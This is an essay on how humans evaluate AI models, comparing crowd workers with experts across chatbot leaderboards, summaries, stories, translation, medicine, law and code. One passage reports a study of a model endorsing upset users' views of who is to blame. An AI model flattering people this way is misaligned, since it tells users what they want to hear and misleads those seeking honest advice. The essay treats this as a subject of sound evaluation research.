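People may also judge differently when they're testing a model than when they want an answer. Scale AI looked into this in late 2025, after the default version of OpenAI's GPT-5 ranked 19th of 22 models in its *SEAL Showdown* despite doing well on standard benchmarks. That ranking used style control, a statistical adjustment that removes the estimated effect of length, formatting and similar features. GPT-5 Chat, a version without extended reasoning, shared first place.

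GPT-5 ranked lower the more it reasoned before answering: 14th at low effort, 19th at medium and 21st at high. Scale AI reports the same pattern without style control, except that the low and medium settings tie for 18th.

A larger share of coding prompts wouldn't have improved GPT-5's low rank on Showdown, even though OpenAI had optimised the model for code. When Scale AI ranked 18 models separately on coding and on everything else, the default GPT-5 came 16th on coding and 14th on the rest. But the coding questions people ask in a chat may be unlike the long programming jobs OpenAI had in mind.

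Scale AI then asked annotators to write prompts that would bring out differences between GPT-5 and 12 other models. GPT-5 still lost to 11 of the 12. Leaving out ties, it won 25% of its comparisons with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its best result was 53% against OpenAI's o4-mini. Scale AI reports 846 comparisons in total, although the counts for the 12 opponents add up to 918. With so few comparisons per opponent, the results against o4-mini, o3 and Llama 4 Maverick are too close to show which model annotators preferred, but the other nine are clear losses for GPT-5.

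The everyday setting therefore can't fully explain GPT-5's low rank, though it could be part of the reason. Scale AI published ranks for the ordinary chats but win rates for the test, so readers can't tell whether GPT-5 did somewhat better when people set out to test it.

Both groups also came from Scale AI's own contributors. If these people unusually dislike how GPT-5 answers, the model would do worse in both settings. Scale AI would have needed to run both versions with a second group from somewhere else to separate the effect of the setting from that of the people.

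### Hard prompts and expert prompts

Easy questions can hide differences between models, because every model answers them well. In 2024 Arena added a separate ranking for hard prompts. Li and colleagues had an AI model, Llama-3-70B, check more than a million prompts for seven features:

- a specific request
- domain knowledge
- complexity
- problem-solving
- creativity
- a need for technical accuracy
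- a real-world application

Arena counted a prompt as hard if it met at least six of its criteria for difficulty, and about 20% did. "Hello" meets none, while a request for the exact amounts of each nutrient needed to grow lettuce in water meets six. An AI model sorted the prompts, but Arena's users still decided which answers won. Llama-3-8B, a small model, was about level with an early GPT-4 on English prompts overall but well behind it on the hard ones.

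This method counts a prompt's features, not how often models get it wrong. Li and colleagues give the integral of e^(−x²) as an example of a prompt with six features, including a real-world application, but it's a standard textbook exercise. By mid-2025, the share of Arena's prompts that counted as hard had risen to 37%. Some of that rise may come from LMArena's new classifier. Its accuracy figures suggest it would label about a fifth more prompts as hard than the old one did.

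In November 2025 LMArena added a more selective category, Arena Expert, and eight rankings for occupational fields. Its descriptions of Arena Expert differ on whose prompts the category includes. The *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a way to find the most expert-level prompts "from real users", which suggests that a prompt qualifies by its content. But *Studying the Frontier* attributes the prompts to "expert users", and a help page from Arena (2026) to "expert contributors".

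Rankings depend heavily on the category of prompt. In the general ranking of December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had 1460 points and Grok 4.1 had 1465, so Opus would be expected to win about 49% of their comparisons. On expert prompts, Opus had 1545 and Grok 1440, which raises Opus's expected win rate to 65%. Models that reason at length before answering typically gained 15 points on expert prompts, while the others lost 9. Scale AI saw the opposite with GPT-5, and Opus 4.5 itself gained more without extended reasoning than with it.

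LMArena attributes the wider gaps between models on expert prompts to experts' higher standards. The questions could equally be the cause, since a hard question gives a weaker model more chances to fail. The person who writes an expert prompt on Arena also votes on the answers, so the questions and the voters change together.

The person asking a question may well not be an expert in its subject. Gu and colleagues could check this on Showdown because Scale AI has its users' résumés. Only 24% of questions about the clinical treatment of severe psychiatric disorders came from people working in healthcare, and 17% of those about drafting court pleadings, motions and briefs came from legal professionals. The researchers went by each person's latest job title, so some of the others may have been students or retired professionals, but many were probably patients, relatives or people handling their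 own lawsuits.

Health professionals ask harder questions. Gu and colleagues' classifier rated 61% of professionals' medical questions as highly difficult. But professionals ask only 11% of the health questions on the app. If 20% of everyone else's health questions were that difficult, professionals would have written about 27% of the difficult ones.

Voters' professions appear to affect their choices even when the subject is the same. On 32,535 coding comparisons, software engineers favoured the Claude 4.5 models more than other users did. Across all subjects, adding the user's profession improved predictions of the votes even after Gu and colleagues accounted for topic. But with more than 100,000 comparisons, even a small effect would be statistically significant, and engineers may also have asked different coding questions. An evaluator would have to show both groups the same answers to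 measure how much the voters themselves matter.

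## Crowd workers or experts for judging ordinary writing

Since well before chatbots, researchers have repeatedly had crowd workers and experts judge the same text. The two groups often disagree, sometimes enough to change which system wins. The reason is harder to determine, and the remedy depends on it. A crowd worker may have rushed, noticed the prose but missed the content, or had nothing to compare the text with. The worker may also have read carefully and liked something the expert didn't, in which case there may be nothing to fix.

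### Smooth text with little in it

Gillick and Liu (2010), in *Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky*, studied eight programs from a 2009 news-summarising competition. For each of 44 topics, a program had to condense ten articles into 100 words. The competition's experts had scored every summary from 1 to 10, and Gillick and Liu had two Mechanical Turk workers score each one again.

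One of the eight programs copied the opening sentences of the most recent article. The experts ranked it sixth for overall quality, clearly below their top three. The workers ranked it first, though its lead over those three was too small to be significant. The copied text read well, and the experts also gave it their highest mark for language, but it ignored nine of the ten articles.

If the program that wrote well but covered little is left out, the workers' average scores put the other seven in the same order as the experts' scores, except for two adjacent programs that were 0.04 points apart. Gillick and Liu conclude that workers are unlikely to reproduce an expert ranking of overall quality. That seems too broad, since the workers badly misjudged only one program. Some of the difference may also come from the materials, because Gillick and Liu gave the workers two summaries written by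 experts instead of the ten articles to save time.

Gehrmann and colleagues also cite evidence that Mechanical Turk workers tend to judge a text's form rather than its content. They cite another finding that workers struggle to judge whether a summary is useful or repeats itself, but that their ratings of other qualities can be used if researchers interpret them carefully.

An obvious remedy is to tell workers to look at the content. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) tested something close to this. In the study, 780 Mechanical Turk workers read short stories, news articles and recipes and guessed whether a person or a machine had written each one. They were right 58% of the time when the machine was GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and 49.9% of the time when it was the newer GPT-3. In a sample of their explanations for the GPT-3 task, 47% of the points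 concerned form, such as spelling and tone, and 25% concerned meaning.

The researchers then gave new workers one of three kinds of brief training. The best, a set of three practice texts with the answers explained, doubled the share of points about meaning to 50%. Accuracy rose only to 55%, however, and the gain wasn't significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately. Paying attention to content evidently doesn't make someone good at judging it. But the study had no expert group, and passages of little more than 100 words may not have held enough clues for anyone. Spotting machine-written text is also a different task from judging quality, since readers may be unable to tell GPT-3's recipe from a person's because there is nothing wrong with it.

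### Haste and the missing comparison

*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) compared Mechanical Turk workers with three English teachers. Both groups used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate 200 short stories by Reddit users and 200 that GPT-2 had written from the same prompts. GPT-2's stories often strayed from the prompt within a few sentences, so the human stories should have scored much higher. Both groups gave the two kinds of story similar marks for grammar. The table shows how far ahead the human stories were on the other three qualities.

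| Who rated, and how | Coherence | Relevance to the prompt | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Workers, each seeing one kind of story** | 0.10 to 0.29 | 0.02 to 0.27 | −0.05 to 0.31 |
| **Workers, seeing both stories side by side** | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| **Teachers** | 0.65 | 1.28 | 0.73 |

The ranges in the top row come from repeating the ratings of the human stories with new workers on three days. On some days, the workers saw almost no difference between a person's story and GPT-2's.

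When workers who met the same hiring requirements saw the stories side by side, the gap between their ratings of human and GPT-2 stories was about two-thirds of the teachers' gap on all three qualities. This is the cleanest test of any of the explanations, because little else changed except the fee, which went up to cover the extra reading. It also shows that the original comparison was unfair to the workers. The same three teachers rated all 400 stories, and they had already rated 200 human ones by the time they reached GPT-2's. They said they had needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, but most workers rated only one or two.

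*Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) describes another test, in which three new teachers rated the human and GPT-2 stories mixed together in random order. They still clearly preferred the human stories on everything except grammar, but like the earlier teachers, they saw both kinds. Measuring what a teacher's training adds would require giving crowd workers the same 400 stories.

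Pairwise comparison gives every rater a second text to judge against, which is a good reason to prefer it to a rating scale when the raters are crowd workers. But it doesn't guarantee sensible answers. Gillick and Liu tried it first and gave it up, partly because individual workers would prefer one summary to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

Crowd workers' haste also affects their ratings. Mechanical Turk's timings overstate how long workers spend on each task, because workers open several at once and the clock runs on all of them. Karpinska and colleagues instead calculated the real times from the gaps between submissions. One worker who appeared to average six minutes a story had a true median of 13 seconds. Removing everyone with a median below 40 seconds discarded about 42% of the ratings. On one of the three days, this raised the average coherence mark for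 human-written stories from 3.92 to 4.33, almost the same as the teachers' 4.38. The grammar mark rose only to 4.04, well below the teachers' 4.50.

So haste probably explains much of the difference in coherence ratings. The evidence for this is weaker than for the effect of the side-by-side display, because people who read slowly may also be more careful in other ways. The result covers only the human stories, so it doesn't show whether the slower workers would have given GPT-2 lower ratings.

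### Errors that readers miss

Advice can be wrong in a way that a story can't. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 everyday questions, most with deliberate flaws, and corrected the results by hand. On how to deal with stress, the version with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Mechanical Turk workers, 377 in all, compared the versions in pairs. The experts, 20 people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries, judged 200 of the 5,280 comparisons. The table gives Elo ratings for six of the versions.

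| Version of the answer | Workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct, about 100 words** | 1091 | 1162 |
| **One minor factual error** | 1074 | 1137 |
| **Several minor factual errors** | 1032 | 1024 |
| **Several major factual errors** | 1025 | 892 |
| **Correct, with grammatical mistakes** | 1015 | 1108 |
| **Correct, about 50 words** | 970 | 1029 |

By these ratings, a correct answer would beat one with several major errors 83% of the time among the experts but only 59% among the workers. Wu and Aji warn in their abstract that judges are more lenient toward factual errors than toward bad grammar or brevity. For major errors, that is true of the workers, though the margin over bad grammar is tiny, but not of the experts, who rated the ungrammatical answers 216 points above those with major errors. Each version appeared in only about 33 of the experts' comparisons, so small differences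 in their ratings could be chance, but a 216-point gap probably isn't.

Doubting Floga doesn't require a master's degree, so the workers' main problem was probably not a lack of knowledge. They also couldn't click straight through, because the page made them wait 20 seconds before submitting. They might have noticed the errors but cared more about fluent prose. Wu and Aji tested this by asking for separate judgements of accuracy, helpfulness and language. If the workers had noticed the errors, their accuracy scores should have reflected them. Separate judgements greatly improved the results of GPT-4, which also acted as a judge, but didn't significantly improve the workers' results, so the workers seem to have missed many of the errors altogether.

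Wu and Aji also report a kappa of only 0.08 between workers and experts. This may not reflect badly on the workers, since the experts' kappa with GPT-4 was just 0.09. Only one expert judged each comparison, so there is no way to tell how much the experts would have agreed with each other.

Translation errors can take training to see. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers and professional translators to score the same translations on the same scale from 0 to 6. There were ten sets of translations from English to German and ten from Chinese to English, including some by people. For Chinese to English, the professionals ranked both human translations above all the machine translations, while the crowd workers ranked a machine translation first and one of the human translations seventh.

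For German, the researchers included a human translation that deliberately strayed from the original's wording. The professionals ranked it third, above every machine translation, while the crowd workers ranked it fifth, below two machine translations. Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowd workers favour literal translations because they are easier to rate.

The ranking changed more for Chinese than for German. The workers and professionals agreed on which translation was better in 42 of the 45 pairs for German, but in only 27 for Chinese. Much of the change in the Chinese ranking hardly matters, because the professionals scored all eight machines within 0.14 points of each other. It matters more that the workers ranked the human translation seventh, because the professionals had scored it well above the best machine.

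Workers also gave nearly everything a high score. Their averages for German ranged from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ranged from 3.32 to 5.16. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) describes the same leniency in an 11-language project, where crowd workers rated machine translations higher than professionals did and corrected very little.

A separate group of professionals marked every error they found, counting most major errors as five points and most minor ones as one. Their rankings were close to those of the professionals who had only given scores, so hiring translators affected the rankings more than using an elaborate method did. Marking errors separated close competitors better, but it takes a lot of work. A reliable ranking needs about 950 ratings per system for German and 3,700 for Chinese.

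Freitag and colleagues' largest contrast is between this error marking and the official scores from WMT, an annual translation competition. The rankings from the two methods correlated weakly for German and negatively for Chinese. The paper's conclusion attributes the official scores to crowd workers, but for German the raters were a mix of researchers and translators. For Chinese they were crowd workers, who compared each translation with a human translation instead of the original text. Neither contrast isolates the effect of expertise the way the comparison on the shared 0-to-6 scale does.

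Earlier research on translation was more encouraging about crowd workers. Callison-Burch (2009) found that their judgements could come close to those of experts, but the experts were computational linguists who built translation systems. An evaluator who reads that a crowd "matches experts" should check which field those experts work in.

### Trained writers and other readers of AI fiction

The largest recent comparison, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), concerns literary prose. The researchers recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. The writers imitated 50 famous authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang, in passages of up to 450 words. Three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions and sample passages. The researchers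 also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

The 28 writers then served as the expert raters, though they never judged their own passages. They and 516 college-educated crowd workers from Prolific compared human and AI passages blind, judging which was better written and which was closer to the author's style.

The paper reports the results as odds ratios, which can make the preferences look stronger than they were. An odds ratio here divides the AI passage's odds of winning by the human passage's odds. Since one wins whenever the other loses, the ratio is the square of the AI passage's ordinary odds. If *p* is the share of comparisons that the AI passage wins:

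$$\text{odds ratio} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

The experts' odds ratio for the quality of the prompted models' writing was 0.13, which the paper describes as a preference of about eight to one for the human text. But that ratio corresponds to choosing the AI passage 27% of the time, a preference of less than three to one. The table shows the prompted models' results converted to percentages in this way, and the paper's own percentages for the fine-tuned model.

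| | Experts choosing AI | Crowd workers choosing AI | Experts' kappa | Crowd workers' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompted models, quality** | 27% | 57% | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| **Prompted models, style** | 29% | 51% | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| **Fine-tuned model, quality** | 58% | 70% | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| **Fine-tuned model, style** | 74% | 80% | 0.54 | 0.26 |

When the models were only prompted, crowd workers and experts disagreed on whether the AI or human passages were of higher quality. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI passages, crowd workers by a wider margin. All three models are long out of date, so the difference between the two groups is more useful than the percentages themselves, which are weak evidence of how well current models write.

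Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, report what appears to be the same experiment with 131 crowd workers. They find no significant difference between the groups after fine-tuning, but they counted only the majority verdict on each of 90 pairs. With so few verdicts, only a gap of about 14 percentage points or more would be significant, and theirs was 6.7, so the larger study's finding that a gap remains is more convincing.

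Raters also had to explain their choices in two to five sentences and quote the passages. Crowd workers mostly praised writing that flowed and was easy to follow. Experts wrote more, averaging 126 words to the crowd workers' 79, and discussed the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and particular images. One crowd worker complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "so unbearably long". Wallace is known for very long sentences, so the complaint is a mistake when judging which passage sounds more like him, though it's a reasonable opinion about which is better written.

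Because everyone had to give reasons, skimming is a less likely explanation here than in the Mechanical Turk studies. But the experts had also written the human passages, and most had similar training, so they may have favoured the kind of writing they had learned to do.

The experts may also have recognised which passages were written by AI. A detection program flagged 97% of the prompted passages as machine-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted passages, experts gave lower ratings to those that the program scored as more machine-like, while crowd workers were much less sensitive to this. Clichés accounted for only about 16% of that link. The experts could have been reacting to other weaknesses in the prose, or marking down anything that sounded like a chatbot. This is less of a concern when evaluators compare AI models only with one another, because every answer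 comes from a machine.

### When the ordinary reader is the right judge

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) argue in *The Reader is the Metric* that judgments of literature may have no correct answer, whereas the comparisons so far have treated experts' judgments as correct. For each of 101 readers from five earlier studies, they trained a separate statistical model to predict the reader's preferences from 17 features of the text, such as sentence length and variety of topics. They then grouped the readers by which features mattered most, without using their backgrounds. Most lay readers fell into one group and most experts into the other. The mainly lay group gave more weight to readability and rich vocabulary, and the mainly expert group to themes, rhetorical variety and shifts in emotion.

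The groups may seem to differ in taste because they read different stories. Some of the critics compared AI fiction with stories from *The New Yorker*, while one set of lay readers judged film synopses by ordinary writers. Features that separate good writing from bad in one collection may not do so in another.

*Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) has a similar limitation, because its experts and crowds judged different pairs of texts. An AI judge's novelty scores matched both groups' preferences, while its scores for pragmaticality, meaning how well an expression suits its context, matched only the crowds'. Chakrabarty and colleagues' study is better evidence of a real difference in taste, because both groups read the same passages.

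The practical case for ordinary readers is that they are often the customers. A publisher of popular novels sells mostly to people without a degree in creative writing, so the crowd workers' 57% is more relevant to its sales than the experts' 27%. If a firm is choosing a model for its customers and the customers find Model B's answers clearer, an English teacher can't show that they are wrong. Chakrabarty and Dhillon themselves say that expert writers don't always represent the people who buy books.

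The argument fails when readers would change their minds if they knew more. Someone may prefer the smoother translation of a contract, but not after learning that it leaves out a clause. People who need a translation usually can't read the original, so they can judge whether the translation reads well but not whether it is accurate. The evaluator then needs experts, even though the intended readers are not experts themselves.

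Discussion between raters can help separate mistakes from differences in taste. Karpinska and colleagues had two of their teachers review 60 cases of strong disagreement together. The teachers first rated the stories again, and in about 20% of cases one of them disagreed with their own earlier rating. After discussing the rest, they agreed on 80% of the stories, and the remaining disagreements came from differences in how strict the teachers were. The researchers left out likability because they considered it subjective. An evaluator could pair crowd workers with experts in the same way. If a worker changes a verdict after seeing an overlooked sentence, the original verdict was probably an error, although some workers might just defer to the expert.

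The low agreement among crowd workers, a kappa of 0.08, could reflect either diverse tastes or careless reading. Chakrabarty and colleagues had expected low agreement because ordinary readers' tastes vary. Asking the same people to judge the same pairs again a week later would help distinguish the two explanations, since real tastes should mostly persist. Experts aren't perfectly consistent either. In the summarising competition, some programs produced identical summaries, and experts who scored the same text twice gave it the same overall mark only 53% of the time.

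### Two checks on Arena's votes

People have argued about Arena's voters in much the same terms. In 2024 the platform's researchers had graduate students rejudge a sample of votes and called the agreement high. The company Surge AI later said it had analysed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them.

| | Arena's check | Surge AI's check |
|---|---|---|
| **Choice of votes** | Random samples from two pairs of models | Surge AI gives no method |
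| **Judges** | Berkeley graduate students with a search engine | Surge AI says only "we" |
| **Blind judging** | Yes | Surge AI doesn't say |
| **Agreement with voters** | 73% and 78% with two students, on one pair of models | 48% |
| **Interest in the result** | The researchers ran the platform | The company sells human ratings, including experts' |

Surge AI has a reason to criticise free public votes, since AI labs that distrust them may pay for its raters instead. Arena's researchers had an interest in defending public votes, but they described their method well enough for others to see its weaknesses.

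The two results may be more similar than they look. Arena's higher agreement figures were barely above chance, because voters and students both mostly preferred the same model. Comparisons between models closer in quality would produce much less agreement, however careful the voters were.

The meaning of 48% agreement also depends on how ties were treated. Suppose the voters and Surge AI's judges each chose the left answer 40% of the time, the right answer 40% and a tie 20%. Chance agreement would then be 36%, and 48% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.19, within the range of about zero to 0.4 for Arena's voters and the students. If ties didn't count and each answer won half the time, 48% would be slightly below the 50% expected by chance. Surge AI doesn't give enough detail to tell which case is closer to what happened.

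Surge AI's two published examples are convincing. In one, the voter preferred an answer that said a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, when the round pan has only a little over half the area. In the other, the winning answer put a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene. Both voters would probably have chosen differently if they had known the facts. But Surge AI labels all of its roughly 260 disagreements "wrong" without saying how many concerned facts rather than tone or detail. It also says that voters skim for two seconds, but gives no timings to support this.

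Surge AI also argues that voters reward length, bold type and emojis, a problem that style control tries to correct. A better check would draw votes at random from many pairs of models. At least two experts and one new Arena visitor would judge each pair of answers again without seeing the original vote or the models' names, and the experts would note whether any disagreement concerned a fact or a preference. The new visitor is essential because visitors might disagree with one another as often as Surge AI disagreed with them.

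## Crowd workers or experts for medicine, law, science and code

A patient who asks whether two medicines are safe together can't easily check the answer, and a wrong answer can sound as convincing as a right one. Raters can judge only how convincing an answer sounds unless they know the subject or can check the facts, for example by consulting a drug reference, reading the text of a law or running the code.

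### Medical advice that sounds right

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 patients' questions from a website where doctors answer them and had GPT-3, an early language model, answer the same questions. Four physicians rated 56% of the AI answers as high-accuracy and 44% as low-accuracy. Then 96 online participants each judged whether ten answers were valid, without knowing who had written them. They accepted 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. The difference between 87% and 81% wasn't significant, so people trusted the low-accuracy AI answers about as much as the doctors' answers.

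However, an answer was labeled "low accuracy" even if one physician called it accurate and three said "maybe", so some of these answers may have contained no definite error. The physicians also knew that a machine had written them. Three of them later rated the doctors' answers as well, and scored the AI answers lower. Six other physicians, who didn't know the sources, found no significant difference. The first group may therefore have trusted the AI answers too little, which would explain some of the apparent overtrust among lay people.

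*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 30 questions from a medical forum. Five physicians saw clear differences between the models and rated ChatGPT's answers the most accurate, while ten lay people liked all three models about equally. But the physicians rated qualities such as accuracy and potential harm, while the lay people rated trustworthiness, clarity and whether they could act on the advice, so the study can't show that the lay people missed errors. The more accurate the physicians thought a ChatGPT answer was, the harder the lay people found it to understand, but this is weak evidence because there were only ten lay raters, with an average age of about 25.

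The best comparison gave experts and lay raters nearly the same checklist. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied endorsement in GPT-5.6's replies to Reddit posts by people who were upset or wanted advice. Endorsement means adopting the poster's view of what happened or who is to blame, for example by agreeing that a friend who cancelled dinner doesn't care. Two clinically trained raters agreed on 30 instances. The lay raters were 94 adults from Prolific, with about three assigned to each reply, and a majority caught 18 of the 30 (60%).

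Lay raters also found friend-style replies about as helpful as therapist-style ones, although the friend-style replies endorsed more. A vote on helpfulness would have missed that difference. Endorsement isn't always harmful, since sometimes the friend being discussed has behaved badly, and the trained raters found it hard to judge too. Their kappa with each other was 0.40, and the average lay rating agreed with the average trained rating at 0.41. Averaging several raters raises agreement, so the similar figures don't show that lay people judge as well as clinicians, but they suggest that part of the difficulty comes from the concept itself.

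### Legal advice from a lawyer and from ChatGPT

Lay people slightly prefer ChatGPT's legal advice to lawyers' when they don't know which is which. Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, had British lawyers and ChatGPT answer the same 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law. Fifty people in the UK rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on the advice, and gave ChatGPT an average of 7.23 and the lawyers 6.74. A repeat with 78 new people gave averages of 7.08 and 6.82. Another 50 people, who knew the sources, showed no significant preference.

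These gaps are small, and the researchers may have widened them by cutting the lawyers' restatements of the client's situation, which clients might find reassuring. The researchers also didn't score the advice for correctness, so the study doesn't show that people preferred wrong answers.

In one of the questions, a homeowner wrote that the council had refused permission for a metal fence and insisted on timber. ChatGPT advised complying. The lawyer answered that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its material or colour, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. Both answers cite legislation, and a lay rater who doesn't know planning law has little basis for choosing between them.

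### Code and everyday physics

Code is easier to check, because a rater can run it. *BigCodeArena* (2025) describes an open platform where visitors can try both programs before they vote. Two programmers with more than five years' experience judged 470 of the comparisons again and agreed with 80% and 86% of the votes (kappas of 0.61 and 0.72). Their kappa with each other was 0.67, so the voters agreed with the programmers about as well as the programmers agreed with each other. Agreement was much lower when students rechecked Arena's chat votes. Running the code probably helped, but visitors to a coding site are also likely to know some programming.

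People can vote for a program that doesn't work, because someone who tries it for ten minutes can miss a bug that appears only with unusual inputs. They also care about more than correctness. Across 31 models, *SWE-IF* (2025) found that a score combining whether code worked with how well it followed the user's instructions predicted human preferences much better than either measure alone. Programmers also differ over comments, readability and how to divide a program into parts, which *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) treats as matters of taste that don't affect correctness. Evaluators can use automated tests to check whether code works and have programmers spend their time judging these other qualities.

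People without expertise can make some scientific judgements from everyday experience, though not about how a protein folds. In *PhyGround*, Lin, Akbari and colleagues (2026) gave 459 people brief training and had them rate whether AI-generated videos obeyed physical laws, such as that unsupported objects fall. Excluding ties, two raters agreed on which of two videos was better only 73% of the time. But random halves of the raters ranked the eight video models in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.93. No physicists checked the ratings, so both halves could share the same mistakes, which seem more likely for reflections in a mirror than for falling balls.

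### How far experts agree

Experts disagree more than outsiders might expect. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether answers met written criteria in HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert compared a chatbot's answers with physicians' answers to 70 questions about medicines.

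In law, *SoK* (Nagl, 2026) reviews research on how people grade exams, including a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors marked the same essays. For *LEXam* (2025), three legal experts scored 50 exam answers. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 51 practising lawyers judge AI-written legal work, such as counter-arguments to a brief or an email advising a client.

| Raters and task | Source | Agreement |
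|---|---|---|
| **Physicians: does the answer meet the criterion?** | Borgohain and Mariathas | Unanimous in 77.5% of cases |
| **Evaluators of drug advice: which answer is better?** | *Human vs. artificial intelligence* | Alpha 0.94 |
| **The same evaluators: does it contain a factual error?** | *Human vs. artificial intelligence* | Alpha 0.49 |
| **Law professors: what grade?** | Nagl | Reliability of one professor 0.58 |
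| **Legal experts: what score out of 10?** | *LEXam* | Correlation 0.70, average difference 1.95 points |
| **Lawyers: which work is better?** | Yang and colleagues | 66% with the majority of the other lawyers |
| **Programmers: which program is better?** | *BigCodeArena* | Kappa 0.67 |

Alpha and kappa correct for chance agreement, but the percentages don't. The physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so two of them would agree about 65% of the time by chance, and their kappa is only about 0.36. Lawyers choosing at random would agree with the majority half the time. The lawyers also saw different versions of the work, which probably lowered their agreement.

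The drug-advice study supports a confident conclusion that the physicians gave better answers than the chatbot, but not a reliable estimate of how often the chatbot was wrong. Each of the three evaluators preferred the physician's answer in at least 68 of the 70 cases. However, the beginner found factual errors in 46% of the chatbot's answers, the advanced evaluator in 33% and the expert in 56%. Because the study had only one evaluator at each level, it can't show how much of this difference comes from experience.

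As with Arena's votes, a ranking based on thousands of judgements can be reliable despite such disagreement. But those thousands of judgements don't help a hospital that wants to know whether one particular answer is safe. In HealthBench, physicians split on 26% of cases about emergency referrals, where a clear verdict matters most.

More experts per answer make the average steadier. If one rater's reliability is *r*, meaning the share of the variation in grades that reflects real differences between the answers, the reliability of the average of *k* raters is:

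$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

For the law professors, *r* was 0.58. The formula gives 0.81 for three professors and 0.96 for all 17, which is what the 1968 study found. The lay raters who looked for endorsement had an *r* of 0.08, so it would take about 46 of them per reply to reach 0.80. Even then, that value would mean only that a second group like the first would give similar ratings, which could still be wrong.

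### Written criteria and evidence to consult

Written criteria usually raise agreement among raters. Nagl finds that they do so most when experts write them for the particular task and raters also get training or marked examples. For *LP-Eval* (2026), two legal experts used structured criteria to judge short statements of law drawn from court cases, and their agreement was 0.94 on a chance-corrected measure. An AI judge agreed with experts at 0.91 and 0.93 when it followed the same steps, but at 0.85 when it gave only an overall score. The experts didn't repeat the task without the steps, so this comparison is evidence only about the AI judge.

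Even with criteria, however, HealthBench's physicians split on 22.5% of cases. The criterion being applied explained only 4% to 7% of the variation in disagreement. When a conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high, enough to turn a 20% rate into 39%. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Evaluators should therefore give physicians the details they would normally ask for, such as the patient's age and other medicines. This would remove only a small part of the disagreement, since missing context and ambiguous wording explained about 3% of it, but it takes little effort.

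Criteria can also lead raters to agree on the wrong verdict. A legal problem often has more than one defensible solution, and if the marking sheet lists only one, all the raters may mark a good alternative as wrong. German examination law forbids marking a defensible solution as wrong, and evaluators of legal AI would benefit from the same rule.

Yang and colleagues found that lawyers were better at telling good legal work from worse when they compared two versions than when they scored versions against expert-written criteria. An AI model wrote each piece at three intended levels of quality, following the researchers' instructions. Lawyers who compared two versions chose the one intended to be better 67% of the time. When lawyers used the criteria, that version scored higher only 54% of the time, counting ties as half. Scoring a version took a median of 4.7 minutes, compared with 1.9 minutes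 for a comparison.

Much of that advantage may come from length. The better versions were usually longer, and when the researchers reversed this in a follow-up, they estimated that length accounted for about two-thirds of the lawyers' preference above chance. Without the effect of length, the 67% would fall to roughly 56%, close to the result for the criteria. Some of the longer answers were probably more thorough, so 56% may be too low. Comparisons still seem better for ranking models quickly, but an evaluator who needs to know what is wrong with an answer has to ask about specific faults.

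### What experts cost and what they miss

Yang and colleagues value their lawyers' time at $125 to $1,000 an hour, or about $48,500 for some 3,070 judgements on only 30 tasks. Each judgement therefore cost roughly $16. At such prices, evaluators are tempted to use one expert per answer, as in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026). Its seven law-faculty graders each took one subject, so a specialist graded each answer, but nobody gave a second opinion.

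The alternative is to let experts judge outside their specialty. The five physicians in Afolabi and colleagues' study worked in fields that included dermatology, radiology and anaesthetics, and all rated answers to whatever the forum's users asked. It is unclear how much this matters. Borgohain and Mariathas found no more disagreement when physicians worked outside their own field, but they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that person had graded, so they could easily have missed an effect.

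Experts can rate an AI's answers highly without endorsing its use. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), therapists rated AI answers above those of human therapists, yet only about 25% would recommend AI to patients even for general information. Experts may also be poor judges of how an answer comes across to someone who is ill or worried.

### Oncologists and cancer patients on the same answers

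Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages*, collected 4,257 written consultations between Chinese oncologists and cancer patients, and had GPT-4 answer the same questions. Three other oncologists and 20 people in treatment for cancer then judged both sets of answers. The table covers the 1,893 consultations about treatment decisions.

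| Judges and verdict | GPT-4's answers | Physicians' answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Oncologists: fully accurate** | 96.9% | 98.0% |
| **Oncologists: fully complete** | 97.6% | 96.9% |
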